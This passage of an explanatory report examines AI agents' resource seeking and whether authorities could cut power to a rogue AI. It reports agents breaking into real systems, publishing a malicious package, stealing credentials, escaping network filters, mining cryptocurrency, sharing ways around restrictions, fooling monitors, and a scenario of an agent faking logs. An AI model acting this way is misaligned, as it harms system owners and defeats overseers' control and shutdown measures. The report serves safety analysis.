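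*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. Some joined to obtain infrastructure or credentials that the agents could share.

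This case is the closest recorded match to the argument from instrumental goals. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped considering their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Agents also used the board to pool computing power from runs that should have been separate. They interfered with each other's work, as expected from step 2 of the warning. One agent complained that another group's constant updates were blocking its queue and that the group had ignored requests to pause.

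Other agents read the board and refused to take part. OpenAI also ran the test without the instructions and safeguards it gives customers' versions. With ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test fell by a factor of more than 100.

### Claude looks for money

Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

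Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and credentials from one of them gave the model access to a security company's database.

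Mythos 5 sought money as an instrumental goal, several steps removed from its assigned one, and found another way when it could not get any. The other three incidents also involved unauthorised access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

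Anthropic found no evidence that the model in any of these incidents had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. It discovered the incidents only later, by searching old transcripts. One type of monitor that it tested afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the harm as not real.

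### The September pause

The case that led OpenAI to pause work on its strongest models involved much less damage. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. If it contacted the chatbot for help with its search, it was using another company's or user's compute as well as internet access, though probably very little.

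OpenAI's written argument that the training was safe, called a safety case, had relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause ended on 1 October.

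These task-driven cases support a limited form of step 1. Agents do take compute and access that seem useful for an assignment, even if they have to break a rule, and one also looked for money. The cases don't show that agents want resources after the assignment ends. Companies may also be encouraging this behaviour in training. Wiblin, discussing METR's findings, argues that developers reward models for solving problems aggressively, or more precisely for convincing their graders that they have. He quotes METR's observation that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

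### Assistants that didn't know when to stop

An agent can also use up resources it isn't trying to acquire. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a live test in February 2026 of six assistants running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and permission to run almost any command. For two weeks, twenty researchers gave the assistants ordinary requests and also tried to break them, sometimes by deliberately exhausting their resources. The failures included uncontrolled resource consumption and services that stopped responding.

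One assistant had an instruction to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers revised the instruction over several days and finally limited the assistant to unread messages.

A loop like this doesn't support step 1, since the assistant gained nothing from the extra replies and a better instruction stopped them. It could still contribute to an overload if thousands of assistants had the same fault. Shapira and colleagues also found that the assistants rarely used the tools that let them act on their own schedule. They usually asked a person for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently, which would be surprising if they were trying to accumulate resources.

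### ROME and the cryptocurrency

The best-known case of an AI taking computing power, and the hardest to explain, involves an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers affiliated with Alibaba trained it by reinforcement learning. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations.

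The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred in different runs, and the firewall's timestamps matched times when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted graphics chips from training to mining cryptocurrency. In another episode, it had opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer.

No prompt had asked for mining, and the tasks did not require it. *Let It Flow* calls such behaviours "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning but does not say what goal they served. Money would help the agent with a programming task only if the agent could spend it, and the researchers report no attempt to do so. Training would make mining more common only if episodes that included it earned more reward, and the researchers do not report that either. The agent may have been trying out commands it had learned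 from its training data, but this is a guess, because the account gives no date, no amount of compute and no extract from the agent's reasoning.

The case shows that an agent in training can divert chips from their owner without anyone intending it. It is weak evidence that the agent was seeking money or compute, because accidental mining would have triggered the firewall in the same way. The researchers responded by creating training examples in which the agent completes risky tasks safely.

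### Notes in case of termination

No recorded case clearly shows an agent taking resources to keep itself running. The closest case took place on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages there in six weeks, using 3,700 names. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. Outside researchers discovered the activity and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

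Some posts were about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so it would last longer.

The agent tried to save a page of text, but to keep itself running it would have needed its model's weights and a computer powerful enough to run them. An agent's notes can help other agents with their tasks after it has stopped running, so task-driven behaviour explains the backup page at least as well as self-preservation does. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents found no evidence of self-preservation motives.

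A confirmed case of an agent taking resources to keep itself running would be much stronger support for the warning, because such an agent would need electricity for as long as it ran, whereas one that took resources for a task could stop when it finished. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments resisted shutdown and cuts to their compute, but often apparently to protect their work.

### Getting money and machines unaided

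An agent that escaped its developer's computers would need somewhere else to run. *RepliBench*, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, separately measured the abilities this requires, including obtaining resources. The five models tested could set up machines with cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep a copy running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, although they were improving quickly.

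The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence of how far models have advanced since then. The assistants in *Agents of Chaos* needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. Mythos 5 opened one by itself but could not find the money for a phone number. OpenAI reports that in a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside internet services. The institute considered this unsanctioned, and the connection the model was trying to set up did not work.

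Agents have so far gained much more by breaking into computers than by trying to pay for things. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took control of servers that would have been expensive to rent. An agent that needed eight H100s to run itself would have to pay about $140,000 a year, at $2 an hour per chip. An agent using stolen machines avoids this cost until their owner notices. None of these incidents shows how much an agent could earn if it set out to make money, since Mythos 5 looked for money only briefly while pursuing another goal.

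### Counting the cases

We can't estimate from the known incidents how often agents take resources without permission. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident only after the outside researchers published their findings, and that the company then promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Companies that monitor their agents closely and publish what they find will appear to have more incidents than companies that do neither.

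Even a careful search doesn't yield a useful rate. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which brought the rate to four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the wider search covered far more work that had little to do with hacking. A useful rate would be the share of agents that break in when they have both a reason and an opportunity, but nobody has counted the opportunities.

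The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents from major developers. The count covers faked results and other acts against users' wishes as well as taking resources without permission. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

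### Tighter security or early warning

Many security specialists think existing methods can deal with much of the immediate problem. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far have "generally been security incidents". He accepts that alignment may be a harder problem, but thinks better security is a more attainable place to start if the present danger is agents accessing systems they shouldn't. Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, notes that the agent behind the Hugging Face break-in stood out for its persistence and for exploiting several weaknesses together, but did not invent a wholly new kind of attack.

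The incidents mostly support this view. A test configuration error, an incomplete filter and exposed credentials all contributed, and people can fix each of them. But security practices were developed to stop human attackers, who can't work around the clock. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne warned Hall that 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in.

People more alarmed by the incidents reply that an agent can be dangerous without a sinister goal. Transformer compares the Hugging Face agents to a student who would do anything to pass an exam, yet calls the case textbook misalignment and loss of control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing an earlier set of problems that OpenAI had disclosed, wrote that agents that break restrictions to complete a task show early forms of instrumental convergence. One investigator of the Hugging Face incident wrote on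 Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Taking resources to complete a task would become more dangerous as agents became more capable. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, an agent takes resources when it gains more than it uses up in taking them, and a more capable hacker can take the same servers with less effort. An agent that gave up on paying for a phone number in 2026 might easily find the money a few years later, with the same motive.

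However, more capable models do not necessarily behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to the newer models' training may explain the difference. It is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

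## Who controls electricity now and whether an AI could be cut off

The agents in the recorded incidents went after servers, credentials and internet access. None took control of an electricity supply, and they all used power the data centres were already buying. To get more electricity, an agent would have to use or bypass a system in which people still make most of the important decisions.

### How electricity reaches a data centre

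A company that wants to build a data centre first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load and, if not, what would have to be built. Meanwhile the application waits in a queue. IFP (2026), a US think tank, describes data centres stalled in these queues. In April 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity trade between states, promised to act on the problem by the end of June. New lines take years to plan and build, and *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also reports shortages of equipment and skilled workers.

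The company also signs a contract with the utility that sets how much power the site may draw, what the power costs and who pays for new lines. Some contracts let the utility supply less when the grid is strained. Google, for example, has agreed with US utilities to cut its data centres' demand by up to 1 gigawatt in critical periods. Hydro-Québec can require cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5 per cent of their recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

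Once the data centre is running, a grid operator decides from hour to hour which power stations supply the region. The largest operator in the United States, PJM, covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. Compute Law Blog explains its two main markets. In the energy market, owners of power stations offer electricity at a price, and software accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand. The most expensive offer accepted sets the price for everyone. Suppose one power station offers 500 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, a second offers 300 at $40 and a third offers 200 at $90. If demand is 750 megawatts, the first two are enough and the price is $40. If a new data centre adds 150 megawatts, the third has to run and everyone pays $90. The real calculation also accounts for crowded power lines, so prices vary from place to place.

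In the other market, power stations are paid to commit, about three years ahead, to being available when the grid is most stressed. PJM's auction for 2028–29 did not secure enough capacity to meet expected need (Shaw, 2026, *Power grid auction falls short of meeting 2028-29 energy needs*). PJM cited data centres as a cause, and the Virginia utility Dominion Energy also pointed to the retirement of fossil-fuel power stations.

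If supply runs short, the grid operator uses *curtailment*, an ordered cut in customers' electricity use to protect the grid. PJM (2026) lists five first-level emergency alerts in its summary for July 2026, a month of severe heat. The US Energy Department responded with emergency orders that let grid operators tell large users to switch to their own backup generators, whereas earlier orders had mostly let power stations run without the usual pollution limits (Spotlight PA, 2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a similar order in October.

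A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires utilities to be able to cut off new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more when the grid operator orders blackouts, so that homes don't bear the whole cut.

These rules make O'Sullivan's scenario, in which machines keep their power while a hospital loses it, less likely. But when a data centre loses grid power and switches to its own generators, its chips and any AI on them keep running.

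### A small share of the world's electricity and a large share of Virginia's

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This figure covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or run payrolls. World consumption that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the total.

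The IEA now projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. The agency forecasts total world use of 33,600 terawatt-hours that year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would then account for about 3 per cent of the total and about a tenth of the growth since 2025. Most of the growth would come from other uses, such as industry, cooling and electric vehicles.

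National and local shares are larger. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) puts the US share at about 4.4 per cent in 2023, and CSIS's *AI for the Grid* calls growth towards 10 per cent within this decade a reasonable estimate. Dominion's part of the PJM grid, which covers Virginia, has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Dominion puts their load there at 27 per cent of its previous record for peak demand. AI could contribute to an electricity shortage in Virginia on a hot afternoon, but the global figures don't suggest that it will soon cause a worldwide one.

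### Bills and reliability

The effect on household bills is hard to isolate because utilities are also replacing old equipment and their fuel costs change from year to year. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a projection that growing demand could add as much as $14 to $37 a month to household bills in Virginia by 2040, after inflation. A household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day at 18 cents each pays about $162 a month, so its bill would rise by 9 to 23 per cent. Regulators could still shift much of the cost to the data centres. PJM took steps to curb their demand in August 2026, but the states would have to make sure that any benefit reached household bills (Hafner, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic's electric grid operator is taking steps*).

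Engineers have measured the effect on reliability more directly. Some problems occur when data centres suddenly stop drawing power from the grid. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia pulled free of its metal sleeve. The apparent cause was overheating due to badly tightened bolts, according to Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton (2026), *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Protective equipment isolated the fault within a twentieth of a second, then briefly reconnected the line several times to test whether the fault had cleared. Nearby data centres switched to backup power in response to the disturbance.

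Nearly 3,000 megawatts of demand left the grid at first. This raised the voltage, which made more data centres disconnect, and the total reached about 3,800 megawatts, or almost 4 per cent of all demand on PJM's system. It was the largest event of its kind that PJM had experienced. Operators told power stations to produce less and had the system back within its limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour, and nobody lost power because of it.

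The equipment in each building disconnected because its owner had set it to do so, according to Power Magazine. No AI agent made that choice. The disconnections caused a problem because so many buildings dropped off at once, much like the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment that all moved to the same server. In two similar events in Virginia, in July 2024 and February 2025, about 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid each time. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) lists four events in Ireland, which grew from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 megawatts in May 2025.

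Data centres "should not disconnect from the grid," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. PJM could not require them to stay connected, because no enforceable reliability standard covered them. FERC has ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes such standards, to submit the first ones by 31 December 2026. Those won't yet specify how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate. PJM expects NERC to settle that in 2027.

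### What AI already does on the grid

Some customers already let AI decide when they use electricity. The Chinese company Envision sells industrial parks a system that continuously balances solar panels, batteries and purchases from the grid. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026), Envision's founder calls the sites that use it "autonomous energy managers". This is a seller's description of its own product, but the task suits software well because a battery owner can profit by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling when it is expensive. The World Economic Forum expects millions of buildings, batteries and factories to respond to prices this way.

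AI could also help run the grid. It can detect faults, reroute power and coordinate storage in milliseconds, while human operators need minutes. But adoption is uneven. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA found only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption is covered by policies that make electricity data openly available.

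No one has time to approve the actions of a system that acts in milliseconds. A commentator on Energy Central asks how anyone could establish beforehand that an AI agent able to disconnect a power line in an emergency would never do so wrongly. Ordinary protective equipment also disconnects lines without human approval, but engineers can read its settings and calculate what it will do. This didn't help in the July event, because nobody had worked out the combined effect of the settings at all the data centres in Virginia. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can safeguard against the risks.

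### What would turn this into allocation by AI

At present, people and firms are competing with each other for electricity to run AI. Software does many of the calculations, but people set its objectives and can change them:

| Stage | Who decides now | What software does | What would hand the decision to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | utilities, grid operators, regulators | models the effect of a new customer | an AI ranks or approves applications without review |
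| Contract | managers of the utility and the data centre | forecasts demand and prices | agents sign contracts and control the money |
| Hourly supply | regulators and market members set the rules, and control-room staff can intervene | selects power stations and calculates prices | agents make the offers and can also change the rules |
| Emergency cuts | grid operators and governments | detects faults and opens switches | an AI picks who loses power and nobody can overrule it |

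People can delegate decisions about electricity to AI agents without losing control over them. An agent that runs a factory's battery within limits set by the owner allocates very little electricity, and the owner can switch it off. Step 3 of the warning would begin if agents controlled so much money or equipment that their choices determined who got electricity, and the people affected could not overrule them in time. This seems easiest at the contract stage, because a company can give an agent a budget without asking a regulator. An AI could gain power over emergency cuts only if a grid operator installed it or it broke in.

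People can also refuse to have a data centre nearby, a form of control that the table doesn't include at any stage. Gillin cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities. Activists have organised more than 130 protests, and Martucci lists local opposition among the threats to even high-profile projects. Such opposition can block new sites or send them elsewhere, but it does little to help stop an AI system that is already running, if that is ever needed.

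### The last rung of the ladder

Companies have begun to build their own shutdown systems. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios also explains that the strongest AI systems run across many machines, so a company can't stop one by switching off a single server.

If the companies' systems failed, could the authorities cut the power? Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University, conclude that US authorities could not do so quickly within the law. They describe six responses, each of which becomes relevant when the ones before it fail:

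| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | the AI's developer or the firm using it | the AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | developer, cloud provider | it has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | developer | copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
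| 4. Shut down the building | data centre operator | the operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | internet and data centre companies | one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | utility, grid operator, government | backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response, and it stops everything else in the building. Colgan and colleagues see signs that AI agents can already defeat the first two responses, and the agents in the recorded incidents obtained credentials their operators did not know about.

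Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify, rather than one that threatens civilisation, because officials facing such a threat might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates more credentials for itself under the firm's name and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent gives it false logs.

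In this example, the developer can't act and the firm doesn't know that it should. In other cases, a developer might be unwilling to act for commercial reasons, or officials might not agree quickly enough that an AI is out of control. Several such failures are unlikely to happen at once by chance, but Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause them deliberately, by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

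### Why a shutdown would be slow

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the authorities might not know where the agent is running. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, but running one takes far less compute, so the agent could be running in many more places, and those places are less conspicuous.

Legal and institutional uncertainty causes further delay. As Heatmap explains in *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the rules for the grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and they weren't written for a building whose activities could harm people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order, and an agent might copy itself to another site while the court was deciding.

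Even an immediate cut might achieve little, because data centres have backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site generators kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In the July event in Virginia, thousands of megawatts of computing switched to backup power automatically within about two minutes. The Energy Department's emergency orders can't be used to shut down the computing either, because they direct data centres to use those same generators.

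The grid could probably cope with the disconnection. PJM absorbed the loss of 3,800 megawatts without a blackout, and most individual data centres draw a small fraction of that. The difficulty is establishing who may order the disconnection and making that order cover the generators too.

Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision. The office of Rep. Lieu, who supports kill-switch legislation, describes a proposal that would give a government department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. If a model's weights filled 1 terabyte, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes.

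Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself elsewhere before people detect it and order the shutdown. But the copy would still need suitable chips and a power supply.

### What AI needs from people

An AI that people can't switch off within an hour may still depend on them for everything it uses. Backup generators, for instance, need fuel. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts would burn about 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 a day. It would need 20 deliveries a day from tanker lorries carrying 30,000 litres each. If the site stored two days' fuel, the AI would have ample time to copy itself elsewhere, but the data centre would stop running on the third day without more deliveries.

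The equipment also wears out. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that the power demand of AI data centres swings so rapidly that it damages batteries, generators and cooling systems. The Virginia line failed because of a few bolts, and people then had to inspect the remaining bolts and X-ray the other sleeves. An AI can detect a loose bolt from sensor readings, but a person has to tighten it.

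Chips would last longer than fuel. If 9 per cent failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would remain after seven years, though the cooling would probably fail well before then. New chips come from a few factories that rely on specialised machines, purified chemicals and engineers in many countries, and an AI that had lost human cooperation could not order more.

This dependence is the best reason to doubt step 5, in which people can never reverse what has happened. The Brown report is consistent with that doubt because the two concern different lengths of time. The law might take days to stop an AI that can do serious damage in an hour. Fuel, repairs and chips limit how long an AI could hold out against people over days, months and years. An AI could therefore cause what Stix and colleagues call a bounded loss of control, even if it could not make the loss permanent.

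An AI's dependence on people for electricity protects them only if enough of them recognise the problem and refuse to help. The AI needs fuel suppliers and technicians who will keep working, and most of them would do so for as long as they were paid. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off data centres that bring in revenue, and that they have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs. *Can't we just unplug it?* warns that an AI's abilities might grow very quickly once they pass an unforeseen threshold, in which case faster shutdown mechanisms would be only a "minor palliative".

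People depend on the same infrastructure. A government that shut down a region's grid to cut off an AI would also cut power to its own hospitals, many of which might by then rely on AI for their daily work. Threatening to block fuel deliveries to one site would be much more practical, provided that the government knows which site the AI is using.

### On-site power stations and robots

Some data centre developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power stations. A utility can then cut off less of their electricity, though probably still some. A commentator on Energy Central expects most of these data centres to keep some link to the grid in case their own power station fails, because they cope badly with long outages.

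The independence an AI would gain from on-site power depends on the energy source. A gas-fired power station needs a pipeline, and the pipeline's operator can shut off the gas. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, so an AI that controlled them could run until they broke, but they take up a lot of land and are easy to see and damage. Regulators could also set conditions before a site opens, such as requiring a manual switch that disconnects every source of power, including the batteries. They have the most leverage while a company is still waiting for its permits.

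Robots would make a larger difference, because they could do the work for which an AI now needs people. The first useful ones might replace failed servers or tighten bolts, so the AI would need fewer technicians who could refuse to come. For an AI to be fully independent, robots would also have to mine and refine the materials, make the chips and transformers, repair the power stations, and build more robots. If even one of these jobs still required people, they could stop the rest by refusing to do it, unless the AI had a large stock of whatever that job produced.
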